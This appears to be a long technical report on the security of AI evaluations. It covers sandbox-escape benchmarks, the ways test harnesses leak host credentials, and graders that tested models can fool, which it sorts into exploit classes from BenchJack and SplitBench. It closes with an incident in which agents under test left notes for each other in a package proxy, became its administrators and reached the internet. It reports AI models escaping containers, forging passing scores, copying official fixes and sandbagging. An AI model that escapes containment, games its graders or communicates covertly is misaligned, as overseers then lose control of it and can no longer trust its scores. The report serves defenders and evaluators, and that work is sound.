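SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026 by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, tests whether a model can break out of a Linux container. Marchand and colleagues count it as an escape if the model reads a particular file on the host, outside the container. The model gets a shell in the container, usually with administrator rights inside it. The testers tell the model to get out, but not which weakness they have planted. The benchmark does not cover escapes from a virtual machine, attacks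 through the hardware or attempts to persuade the staff.

In these tests, each container runs inside a virtual machine that acts as the "host", so a model that escapes from the container is still isolated from the machine that runs Inspect.

The 18 scenarios cover three layers. Four involve orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight involve the software that starts containers and the privileges it gives them, and six involve the kernel. A security expert rated each scenario for difficulty from 1 to 5, and two other experts checked the ratings. Level 1 scenarios are obvious misconfigurations that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes, while level 5 scenarios would take one to two hours.

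The researchers first tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with five attempts at each scenario and 2.5 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each succeeding in 40% of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of attempts overall, which implies that it escaped nearly every time in the six scenarios at levels 1 and 2. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% overall.

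Low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. But in 92% of its failures it stopped before its tokens ran out, and it often asked for proof of authorisation. An operator who relied on this score would be relying partly on the model's reluctance, which another prompt might overcome.

A larger token budget raised the success rate considerably, with each tenfold increase adding roughly the same number of percentage points. A sandbox that withstands a model for 100,000 tokens may therefore fail against the same model with a larger budget. This trend is an average over all the scenarios, and a single weakness may not follow it. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to try repeatedly.

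Models also found four routes that the testers hadn't intended. Two used default login details left in the virtual machine, and two exploited a kernel flaw other than the planted one. The testers closed these routes and then checked the transcripts of successful attempts for more. This may be the most worrying result for anyone who runs a harness, because the people who left the default logins in place were specialists building a test about escapes.

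AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that every successful breakout used a previously disclosed weakness. That is less reassuring now, because a later escape went through a package proxy (an internal server that fetches software for machines without internet access), and none of the paper's 18 scenarios includes that route.

Soon after the release, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times more than before. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts, including the hardest ones, which had previously gone unsolved. The larger token budget may account for some of the improvement.

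A crash isn't an escape, because the model gains no access, but it can still be a vulnerability if the sandbox should have kept the damage inside the container. Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding after the model damaged it. Other new models also crashed their sandboxes. In 18 of the 75 crashes, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. The researchers counted crashes as failures, reasoning that in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent.

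### Why some scenarios are private

AISI published only scenarios based on known kinds of weakness and kept a separate set for its own tests, citing security and the integrity of the evaluation. Publishing a scenario with a working solution is reasonable once defenders have had years to fix the weakness, but doing so earlier would help attackers.

Publishing solutions could undermine the benchmark's integrity because they can end up in a model's training data, after which a high score may reflect memory more than skill. One of the benchmark's unintended escapes hints at this. The model used a publicly known default key, and its reasoning showed that it remembered where the key was published. However, outsiders can't check AISI's results on a private set.

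Withholding details may also slow some models much more than others. In a separate experiment, Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for. When the models had few tokens, this hint helped both escape much faster. With more than 100,000 tokens, it still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success in hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

### Defences and a search for misconfigurations

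In August 2025, AISI released a sandboxing toolkit for Inspect with three plug-ins. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes suits larger environments, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk tests.

AISI also published a protocol for choosing between them, which covers three kinds of isolation separately. Tooling isolation limits which tools a model may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from reaching the host, and network isolation controls what it can contact. Separating them makes sense because a test often needs one kind of access without the others. For example, a hacking test may need a dozen connected machines but no internet. AISI's documentation adds that operators shouldn't rely on an ordinary user account to contain a hostile model, since a capable one may gain administrator rights inside its container.

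METR's Hawk goes further at its "strict" level, where a test runs under gVisor or in a virtual machine and can contact only the hosts the tester has named. The test normally reaches them through a proxy outside the sandbox, and by default the proxy allows little more than requests to fetch data. METR acknowledges that even these requests can carry data out, for instance in the address requested. Hawk limits key theft by keeping the keys for calling the model outside the sandbox, where a trusted process makes the calls.

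All of this depends on the platform around the sandbox. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week search of a copy of AISI's own research platform that held no real data. The staff assumed an attacker with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine, who wanted more privileges, other researchers' data or credentials. They tried three methods:

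- A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws.
- An autonomous agent, built as an Inspect test, probed the running system.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

Reading the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". Many of these were less serious than the model claimed or impossible to exploit, and some described trade-offs AISI had made on purpose. Only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, so this method took the most staff time.

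The other two methods both found a real misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. One model found the whole chain for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it.

A search like this looks for access that the operator didn't mean to give. AISI had deliberately granted the internet access behind the incident later that month, so such a search would probably not have flagged it.

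The exercise also tested the same alarms AISI uses on its live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic.

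## How a harness leaks host credentials

A harness may pass a password into the sandbox, where code can obtain it without escaping. Host credentials are the API keys, cloud tokens and passwords available to the harness on the host, and most tests need at least one of them to call the model. A credential leaks when it reaches a person or system the operator didn't authorise to have it, such as the tested model, a colleague who opens a shared log or a stranger on the same network.

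Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system built on a language model that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He argues that the only solution is to remove one of these. A harness that runs agents has the first two almost by design, since it holds keys and processes whatever the model writes. Cutting off the sandbox's network is worth doing, but a key can still leak later if someone emails a colleague a log that contains it.

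### Routes that need no escape

Many harnesses read their API keys from environment variables. When a program starts another program (a child process), the child normally receives a copy of all its parent's variables. A harness that starts a compiler to check an answer may therefore give the compiler the key for the model provider. If the harness runs the model's own commands directly on the host, as Inspect's "local" setting allows, those commands may get the key too. The harness can prevent this by passing on only the variables that a child needs. Putting a key on the child's command line would be worse, because other users of an ordinary Linux or macOS machine can see it there. For that reason, the small software library clickwork doesn't allow this and sends secrets to child processes through environment variables or standard input.

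A harness can also leak credentials through files. A mount makes a file or folder on the host appear inside a container, so an operator who mounts the working directory to let the model see the test's files also shares any .env file in it. A read-only mount doesn't help, since reading a key is enough to steal it. Early instructions for SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, had users put their API tokens in a file called keys.cfg, which the command for starting the Docker container then used. The tool needed the tokens to call a model, but other code in the same container may also be able to read such a file.

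A rented cloud machine can leak credentials even if no key is stored on it. Cloud providers usually run an identity service at a fixed internal address, which gives temporary credentials to programs on the machine that request them. If a sandbox can reach that address, the model's commands may be able to get credentials too. Blocking internet access doesn't necessarily block this service, because it is inside the provider's own network. The credentials expire, often within hours, but that helps little while the code can request new ones. The damage depends on what the operator lets the machine do. A machine that uploads test logs, for example, might have permission to read or overwrite everyone's logs. The operator should block the address from inside the sandbox and give the machine only the permissions that the run needs.

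Logs and transcripts can leak a key even if the sandbox has no network access. Suppose the model in the toy test prints its environment variables instead of listing a directory. The harness passes the output, including any key in it, back to the model and writes it to the log. A harness that records its own requests to the provider may also record the key sent with them, whatever the model does. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises agent developers to put every output, including logs, through the same filter, because each one could leak sensitive data.

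Filters can still miss credentials, however. Sentry, whose software collects errors and other records from running applications, applies a narrower set of rules to AI conversations to keep them readable. By default, these rules remove email addresses, card and bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens, a common form of access key. They don't cover a password in an ordinary sentence. A filter that searches for the exact text of a known key will catch more, but it will still miss a key that the model has encoded or printed in pieces.

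Sharing results can send credentials to another company. Promptfoo offers tests that attack an application to find weaknesses. According to its *Data Handling and Privacy* page for these tests, users without their own OpenAI key or login send their prompts and the application's responses to Promptfoo's servers for grading. By default, Promptfoo doesn't send keys held in environment variables, but it does send authorisation headers, which often contain a key, if a user types them into the forms for setting up the application under test. Promptfoo tells users not to enter real secrets there. This is hard to follow when the application requires a login, so the best option is probably a temporary account made for the test.

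Local web viewers are the last route. If a viewer accepts connections from other machines, anyone on the network may be able to read the logs. Accepting only local connections removes that risk, but a website open in the tester's browser may still be able to make the browser send requests to the viewer, because both run on the same machine. Browsers normally prevent the site from reading the reply unless the viewer's settings allow it, but a request that starts a program can do damage even if the site can't read the reply.

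Crosley's *Loopback is not a trust boundary* describes a flaw of this kind in MLflow 3.9.0. A malicious website could switch MLflow's built-in assistant to full access and then run commands through it. Version 3.10.0 fixed the problem by restricting which sites could call the assistant.

### Three disclosed cases

Of the three tools in these cases, only Promptfoo is an evaluation tool. SWE-agent tries to fix problems reported in GitHub software projects. MCP Inspector is a debugging tool for developers who use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The cases still matter for safety testing because many harnesses also have a log viewer or a local server that can start programs.

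SWE-agent's trajectory inspector shows records of an agent's runs, called trajectories, in a browser. VulnCheck's *SWE-agent Trajectory Inspector Path Traversal File Disclosure* reports a path traversal flaw in versions up to and including 1.1.0. The inspector accepted requests that used references to parent folders to reach files outside the folder it was supposed to show. It also listened for connections from other machines, required no login, and let any website read its responses. Someone on the same network, or a malicious page in the user's browser, could therefore read files the user had never meant to share.

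The flaw exposes only files in the trajectory format, because the inspector can't return any others. But trajectories can contain source code, command output and API keys. VulnCheck gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.7, which excludes harm to other systems, including anything a thief could do with a stolen key.

NIST's *CVE-2026-75482 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, lists a publication date of 17 August. Neither VulnCheck nor NIST names a fixed version. Until there is one, a firewall can stop other machines from reaching the inspector, but not a website open in the browser used to read trajectories. A separate virtual machine that holds only the trajectories being read, with no other sites open in its browser, would deal with both risks.

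GitLab's *GHSA-5xfq-5mr7-426q* (2026) describes a similar flaw in OpenClaw, a path traversal in how it handled transcript files. This flaw was much harder to reach because an attacker first had to log in and OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default, whereas SWE-agent's inspector had neither protection.

Promptfoo can attack an application over several turns, using the application's replies to write the next attack. When Promptfoo's servers write these attacks, they may receive the replies. A setting called excludeTargetOutputFromAgenticAttackGeneration is meant to keep the replies out of this process. *Information Exposure Affecting promptfoo package, versions &lt;0.119.11* (2026), by the security company Snyk, reports that the tool enforced the setting inconsistently before version 0.119.11, so an attacker could obtain sensitive information from the replies. Snyk rates the problem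 as medium severity and advises users to upgrade. It doesn't explain who could receive the replies, so it is hard for users to judge how much they were exposed.

Attacks of this kind are often meant to make the application reveal a secret. If one succeeds, the application's reply may contain a real password, even though the replies themselves aren't host credentials. Under Promptfoo's policy, a user-set exclusion must protect the data it covers, so this kind of failure counts as a vulnerability.

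MCP Inspector had the most serious flaw of the three. The developer works in a web page, which sends requests to a proxy, a local server that starts programs. The security company Tenable found that the proxy required no login, listened for connections from other machines, and accepted requests from any website. An attacker on the same network, or a malicious website that the developer visited, could therefore run code on the developer's machine and read every credential available to the developer's account. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) lists all versions before 0.14.1 as affected, and Tenable gives a CVSS score of 9.4.

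*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) is a second finder's account. Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported the problem to Anthropic on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. Two reports within about three weeks suggest that an attacker could have found it too. GitLab's advisory is dated 13 June. Oligo had also found copies of the tool that anyone on the internet could reach.

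Version 0.14.1 of MCP Inspector requires a session token (a temporary password), accepts only local connections by default, and rejects requests from outside websites. Developers can still turn the token off with a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY". The documentation already told users to run the tool only on trusted networks, but Lumelsky criticises projects that rely on such warnings for assuming that users read them. The new defaults protect people who don't read them, provided they upgrade every copy of the tool, including any that individual projects have installed.

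Promptfoo, by contrast, puts browser access to its local viewer out of scope, and the mirrored copy of its longer security file lists malicious web pages that reach the viewer among the exclusions. Its reason is that anyone who can reach the viewer has the same trust as a command-line user. That is fair for another program the user has chosen to run, but people visit websites without agreeing to let them control their tools. The file describes the viewer's checks against malicious sites as best-effort, so Promptfoo may not treat a bypass as a vulnerability.

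### A secret in a log that only one user can read

Suppose a harness writes an API key to a log on the tester's own machine, and only the tester's account can read the file. Maintainers and finders can reasonably disagree about whether this is a vulnerability.

One view is that a key in the log is a hardening issue, meaning that fixing it would make the product safer even though nobody has broken a protection. Anyone who can read the log already has the tester's permissions and can probably read the key where it was originally stored. Promptfoo generally takes this view of sensitive data that stays within one local account. The longer security file usually rates such cases as low to medium, or higher if the file containing the data reaches another user.

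The opposing view is that logs are made to be shared. Testers send them to colleagues for review, attach them to bug reports and sometimes publish them with their results, which few people would do with a .env file. A log may also stay on a shared server for years after people forget what it contains. Secrets can easily end up in this kind of text. For example, MCP Inspector's fix added a session token that the tool prints when it starts. A developer who pastes that output into a public question while the tool is running exposes the token, though the tool's other new restrictions limit what a stranger could do with it.

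Promptfoo is stricter about its scanner, ModelAudit, and lists scan output that reveals environment variables or API keys as a type of vulnerability. The difference is defensible, because a stranger may have written the scanned file and could try to make the output reveal a key. But a harness also processes untrusted text, namely the model's output.

A credential leaks only when it reaches someone unauthorised, so a credential in a log that stays private is a hardening issue. It becomes a vulnerability if the harness uploads the log or shows it to other users, or if its developers have promised to remove secrets from the log. The hardest case to classify is a harness that records its own API key in a log format intended for sharing. This is better treated as a vulnerability, because a tester who shares the log as intended gives away the key without making any mistake. If the key is there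 because the model printed it, the operator should also ask why the model could read it.

### What to do after a leak

A patch stops a harness from leaking more keys, but anyone who has already copied a key can use it until the operator revokes it. Revoking a key means telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it. The operator should revoke the key before starting a long investigation, even if this interrupts tests in progress. After a flaw like MCP Inspector's, the operator should replace every credential the affected account could read, since code running on the machine could have copied them all.

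The operator should then check the access records of each service that accepted the key, starting from the earliest time it could have leaked. Use from an unfamiliar address or at a time when no tests were running is suspicious. Records with no suspicious use don't rule out theft, because some services keep only daily totals, and a thief who sends a few requests to the same model may look like a tester. Revoking the key doesn't recover what a thief has already obtained, which matters if the key gave access to a model without its usual safeguards.

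The operator should also withdraw any shared logs that contain the key and ask recipients to delete their copies, while keeping a private copy for the investigation. The operator still needs to revoke the key, because someone may already have downloaded the logs. Withdrawing them is worthwhile even after the key is revoked, since they may contain other secrets that nobody has noticed.

Operators can do none of this if they don't know that a leak was possible. NewReleases' *promptfoo-v0.119.12* (2025) dates the release that followed Promptfoo's fix to 24 November 2025, and Snyk dates the disclosure to 1 February 2026, so the fix had presumably been available for more than two months by then. People who upgraded in November were protected from then on, but they may have had no reason to check what the tool had already sent.

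### Keys that are worth less to a thief

An operator can limit the damage in advance by giving each run its own narrowly scoped, short-lived key. For the toy test, the key might work with one model, allow a few dollars of spending and expire after an hour. It couldn't read stored files, create other keys or call an unreleased model, and a copy found in a log the next day would be useless. Separate keys also make the access records much easier to read, because any use of a key after its run has ended is suspicious.

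With these keys, a test that runs for three days needs either a long expiry time or a way to renew the key, and the renewal process must then hold a more powerful credential. Some services don't offer such narrow permissions, so a separate account with a low spending limit is a reasonable second choice there.

A broker goes further by keeping the real key out of the sandbox. It is a small server that runs outside, and it handles a request to the model like this:

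1. Code in the sandbox sends the request to the broker without the real key.
2. The broker checks that the request comes from the current run and asks for something the run may use.
3. The broker adds the real key and forwards the request to the model provider.
4. The broker returns the answer, after removing anything that could reveal the key.

With this arrangement, which METR's Hawk platform uses, the sandbox contains no model provider key for code to find.

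The code can still misuse the broker during the run, for example by spending the whole budget or hiding private data in a request that the broker allows. So the broker needs its own limits on models, spending and destinations, and it should record what it forwards without recording the key. It also needs to authenticate the run, for example with a temporary token that works only with the broker. A broker that accepted requests from any machine or website would have the same flaw as MCP Inspector.

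Keeping the key outside the sandbox does little to stop a hostile scenario author, whose code already runs on the host. If the broker runs on the host too, under the same user account, that code may be able to read the key from the broker's files or memory. An operator who runs strangers' scenario files should put the broker on a different machine, or at least under an account that the harness can't access.

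## When the tested model can falsify its score

A model can stay inside its sandbox, touch no keys and still make the harness record a score it didn't earn. Score integrity means that a reported score reflects only how well the model did the tasks under the rules of the test. Confidentiality concerns who can read keys and answers, and host security concerns what code can do to the machine. The three sometimes fail together, since a leaked answer key usually invalidates the score too.

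Integrity can also fail by accident. In BrokenBench, the fictional benchmark for finding flaws in programs, Abdelnabi and colleagues imagine an agent whose own analysis tool has a bug that makes it crash. The grader checks only for a crash, so the agent gets credit for a flaw that exists only in its own code.

### A benchmark of 100 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks, and the grader runs its tests in the same folder where the agent worked. The agent solves 60 tasks. In 20 of the other 40, it changes a file that the grader relies on, and the grader records a pass. The reported score is 80%, but the true score is 60%. An alarm for sandbox escapes would not go off, because no code has left the sandbox.

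Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and falsifies passes on another 20, for a score of 80%. A model that solves 70 tasks without cheating would rank below it. Dropping the 20 falsified tasks doesn't correct the score, because the first model still gets 75% (60 out of 80) when the tasks it cheated on are excluded. Counting them as failures gives 60%, though the model might have solved a few of them if it couldn't cheat. The only way to find out is to fix the grader and run the test again.

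The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' histories. If those answers count as failures, the score falls to about 61%.

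A model could also deliberately lower its score, for example by failing 20 of the 60 tasks it can solve. No grader can prevent this, since a model can always give a wrong answer. Better graders therefore protect only against inflated scores, and testers of dangerous abilities need other ways to detect a model that is holding back.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent looks for ways to get a high score on a benchmark without doing the tasks. They studied past incidents and sorted the causes into eight classes:

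- **Isolation failure:** the agent and the grader share an environment.
- **Answers shipped with the test:** the agent can reach the reference answers.
- **Remote code execution:** the grader runs text from the agent as code.
- **Judge prompt injection:** a model that grades answers obeys instructions hidden in one.
- **Weak string matching:** the scorer accepts any answer that contains the right word or number somewhere.
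- **Logic gaps:** some path through the scoring code skips a check or treats an error as a pass.
- **Trusting untrusted output:** the grader believes a test report that the agent could have written.
- **Excessive permissions:** the agent has access that the task doesn't require.

The auditing agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, first worked out how each benchmark computes its scores. It then searched for the eight classes of flaw, with some help from ordinary code scanners, and wrote an exploit. The exploit had to run the benchmark through its official command, without changing the benchmark's files before the run. A script supplied the tested model's replies, and the exploit could use only information and actions available to such a model. The agent then checked its own exploit against these rules and listed the tasks on which the exploit had worked.

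BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark and let BenchJack attack it again. The table shows the share of tasks falsely passed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before repair | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 100% | 80% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 100% | 23% |
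| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 100% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 100% | 6% |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 99% | 99% |
| NetArena | Network management | 99% | 69% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| AgentBench | Several kinds of agent task | 33% | 15% |

The exploits are much stronger evidence than the 219 flaws, most of which rest on an AI agent's reading of source code. AISI found that this method produces many exaggerated reports. Some of the percentages may also be misleading. In WebArena, the script that stood in for the tested model also answered some calls meant for the judge. A real model normally couldn't do that, so 100% is probably too high. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show that models use these exploits in normal runs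 or could easily devise them.

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the project's tests run in the same container as the model's code. That code can alter the reported test results, so one short addition passed all 500 tasks.

The first repairs nearly always stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack often found another. Some repairs checked for suspicious files by name, location or size, and the new exploits used files that didn't match. Repairs worked much better when the grader read data from a process or container the agent didn't control. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the four most repairable benchmarks (AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena) below 10%. OSWorld and WebArena reached zero, meaning that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, though a stronger attacker might.

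A much easier check, from the same group's list of 30 questions for benchmark designers, is to run an agent that returns nothing and see whether it scores points on any task.

### Separating the tests from the verdict

Graders often have to run the agent's code to find out whether it works, and once that code runs, it can lie about the result. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, start from this problem and divide known attacks into six classes by what goes wrong:

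- **Disclosure of evaluation information:** the agent obtains the answers or hidden tests.
- **Forged observations:** the grader accepts a false report of success.
- **Tampering with acceptance checks:** the agent changes the tests, or tools they depend on.
- **Cross-case interference:** something left behind by one test changes the result of another.
- **Malicious evidence:** the agent's output attacks the program that reads it.
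- **Access-policy misuse:** the agent uses a permitted service for something the task doesn't need.

Existing harnesses leave several of these attacks open. In Inspect, a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically runs it in the sandbox where the agent worked, and the agent may have left altered files or programs there. The SWE-bench harness uses a fresh container but reads the test results from a log that the agent's code can write to. According to a note in the harness's code, a submission can print lines that report tests as passed. The harness catches these lines only if the test command also ends in an error.

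METR's Task Standard runs the scoring code in the agent's container under a different user account. Harbor, the framework behind the coding benchmarks Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, lets the task author choose where the scoring code runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests the work in the agent's container. DeepSWE uses a separate container, but copies the agent's changes into it before the tests run.

Houlamy and colleagues conclude that only their own framework, SplitBench, prevents forged observations, cross-case interference and malicious evidence by design. They are not neutral judges, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to Inspect, which leaves these design choices to whoever writes the test. A careful test writer can avoid some of the problems, but many test writers are experts in their test's subject, not in security.

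SplitBench separates running the agent's code from judging the results:

1. The agent works in its own environment, which then stops.
2. SplitBench copies the files the agent changed, but only from folders meant for its work.
3. It puts them into a fresh copy of the task's original environment.
4. The Oracle, a trusted program outside that environment, sends in a test's inputs without the expected answers.
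5. A small program called an adapter runs the agent's code on the inputs and returns the outputs.
6. The Oracle compares the outputs with the answers and decides whether the agent passes.

One DeepSWE task asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". In the original benchmark, the answer "ace" is in a test file that runs alongside the agent's code. In SplitBench, the agent's code receives only the expression and has to return "ace". The code can't change its score by reporting that all the tests passed. Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, gets a fresh environment, so one can't interfere with another.

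### What SplitBench costs and what still gets through

Converting the scripting-language task's 12 tests to this design took about 560 lines of new code. Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write the conversions and a second agent review them, with a median of about $10 and just under two hours per task. They converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE for about $3,000, not counting coordination and later corrections.

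SplitBench can't handle tasks whose result is a running service or tasks that set a speed target. In 87 of the 112 tasks converted from DeepSWE, it still relies on the original test program's report of whether existing features work. An agent can forge that report, but this alone isn't enough to pass, because the Oracle checks the new feature separately.

The conversions changed few honest results. When grading the same work, SplitBench and the original graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Agents also took about as long as before. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passed.

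Houlamy and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to get passing verdicts without solving the tasks. When it could read all the grading code but not the answers, 42 of its 168 completed attempts succeeded. With less information, 22 of 139 did. Of these 64 false passes, 47 exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, 12 relied on answers that were already public, three came from code that produced the expected results without the required feature, and two came from mistakes in the conversions. None came from a flaw in SplitBench itself.

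These results are encouraging, but they don't cover container escapes or attacks on SplitBench's network components, because the attacker had instructions not to try either. The researchers admitted a conversion to the study only after it rejected all of its attacks, so SplitBench necessarily accepted none of the 429 attacks written during the conversion work. That makes the comparison with the original graders, which accepted 230 of them, less informative.

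### Whether the environment must be harder to break than its target

Abdelnabi and colleagues require the environment to be more secure than its target because an agent may take the easier route to a high score. Their example is a well-vetted cryptographic library tested on an average Linux system, where escaping the container may be easier than finding a subtle flaw in the library.

Agents don't always cheat when cheating is easier. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with no instruction to cheat, passed 121 and 120 of the 180 tasks in two runs with the original graders, and 118 and 125 in two runs with SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 both times with the original graders, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. If either model had often tampered with the weaker original graders, its scores should have dropped much further under SplitBench. However, METR found that two older models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet,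 cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs. A tester who hasn't met the requirement may still get an accurate score, but has to trust the model not to cheat.

The argument also applies to tests of skills other than hacking. BenchJack's ten benchmarks mostly cover programming and ordinary computer use, and cheating on them often took much less skill than doing the tasks. Even an arithmetic test fails the requirement if the answers are in a file the model can read.

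Only the parts of the environment that hold the answers, decide the verdict and keep the agent away from both need to be harder to break than the task. In SplitBench, an agent's code can take over the whole environment where the tests run and still not learn the answers or decide the verdict. For a difficult test, securing these parts is a more realistic goal than securing the whole environment, but it depends on the isolation holding. SplitBench runs on Docker, and an agent that exploited a flaw in the host's kernel could defeat all of that isolation.

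A secure environment isn't enough either. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file, but the original test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. During the attacks on SplitBench, the agent passed without breaching the environment's security by writing a file that contained every number below ten million.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest testing an environment by giving an agent a budget of, say, $10,000 to compromise it. If the agent fails, and other agents can solve the tasks for less, the scores probably reflect ability. This is a sensible standard, but testers would have to repeat the test for each new generation of models, and they would need an attacker that really tries. When Houlamy and colleagues used theirs to attack the original graders, the model's safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts.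 Anyone who counted those as failed attacks would have thought the graders far safer than they were, since 71 of the 96 completed attempts succeeded.

Testers can also plant canaries, which are random hidden values that the task never requires an agent to read. An agent that repeats one has read something it shouldn't have, and its score can't be trusted. Canaries are easy to add and good at catching copied answers, but they won't catch an agent that forges a pass without reading one.

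### Whether to report a scoring flaw privately

A harness should protect the integrity of its scores, so a defect that lets the tested model write its own result is a vulnerability, even if the host is safe. A weak test, by contrast, is a quality problem that its author can discuss and fix in public. The agent that listed every number, for example, satisfied the check exactly as written.

Some scoring flaws clearly need a private report because they endanger more than the score. In AgentBench, the grading program ran text from the agent as code, in a container that could control the host's Docker service. BenchJack used this flaw only to change scores, but according to Wang and colleagues, an attacker could have taken over the host in one more step. NetArena and OSWorld also ran text from the agent as code on the grading side.

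When only the score is at risk, the case for secrecy is weaker. Publishing the method helps anyone who wants to inflate a result, and the description may end up in the training data of later models. But a tested model may find the flaw without reading about it. An embargo on an ordinary vulnerability delays a warning about attacks that may never happen, but in this case people may already be choosing products or approving releases based on false published scores.

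Wang and colleagues published the exploits in detail and released BenchJack itself. They acknowledge that people could use it to cheat on leaderboards or to probe the machines that host benchmarks, but judge that the benefits outweigh this risk. They describe the repairs as "merged or proposed" and don't say whether they told the maintainers before publication. Publishing without telling them would be hard to defend for the flaws that could give an attacker control of a host.

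Houlamy and colleagues plan to release every successful attack so that maintainers can check and fix their tests. They argue that the harm is limited to scores on two benchmarks and that earlier audits had already disclosed the weaknesses in the original graders. Terminal-Bench has had four newer versions since 2.0, the latest with a hardened grader. Their defence is reasonable for public coding benchmarks, but it wouldn't be for a private test of dangerous abilities that a company uses to decide whether to release a model.

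The best compromise is to publish a warning before the details of the flaw. The finder reports the flaw privately, and once the maintainer has confirmed it, users learn which versions are affected and that scores from them may be wrong. The finder can withhold the details until there is a fix, but only for a few weeks, because some benchmarks, such as FrontierSWE, need a redesign that could be delayed indefinitely. Cheaters can learn from even a vague warning which benchmark to look at, but they can already run BenchJack on any public benchmark. If someone has already used the flaw to inflate a published score, there is little reason to delay the warning at all.

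A flaw in a harness that many organisations install deserves a security advisory, because each organisation has to check which version it used and decide which past results to mark as affected. A public correction and a new score are enough for one weak test in one benchmark.

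## When a test reaches outside systems

A faulty grader mostly hurts people who chose to rely on its scores, but in 2026, agents under test also acted against companies and people who had no part in the test. Here, "incident" means an event in which a test affects outsiders' systems, accounts or data. Vulnerabilities and misconfigurations can cause incidents, but so can a test that runs exactly as its operator configured it.

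| | What has gone wrong | Who needs to hear first | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A product fails to keep a protection it should provide | The maintainer, then every user | How to reproduce the problem, then how to get the fix |
| Misconfiguration | One test or installation has an unsafe setting | Whoever runs it, and anyone who uses the same setup | Which setting to change |
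| Incident | A test has affected outsiders | Those outsiders | What the test touched, when, and what to revoke or check |

One event can involve all three, and telling one group doesn't remove the duty to tell the others. The deadlines also differ. A maintainer may reasonably ask for weeks of secrecy to prepare a fix, but someone whose password an agent has stolen needs to know the same day.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

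OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog, so that agents in its sandboxes could install packages without internet access. Some of these agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking work.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May, two months before the intrusion, during training runs whose tasks lacked a necessary file. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this because OpenAI had given them a shared login that could write files. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw to make Artifactory contact outside addresses for them, and an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access at around the same time.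 A month later, agents used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't have to stop.

The agents overloaded Artifactory, which went down on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage discovered the administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed that day. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

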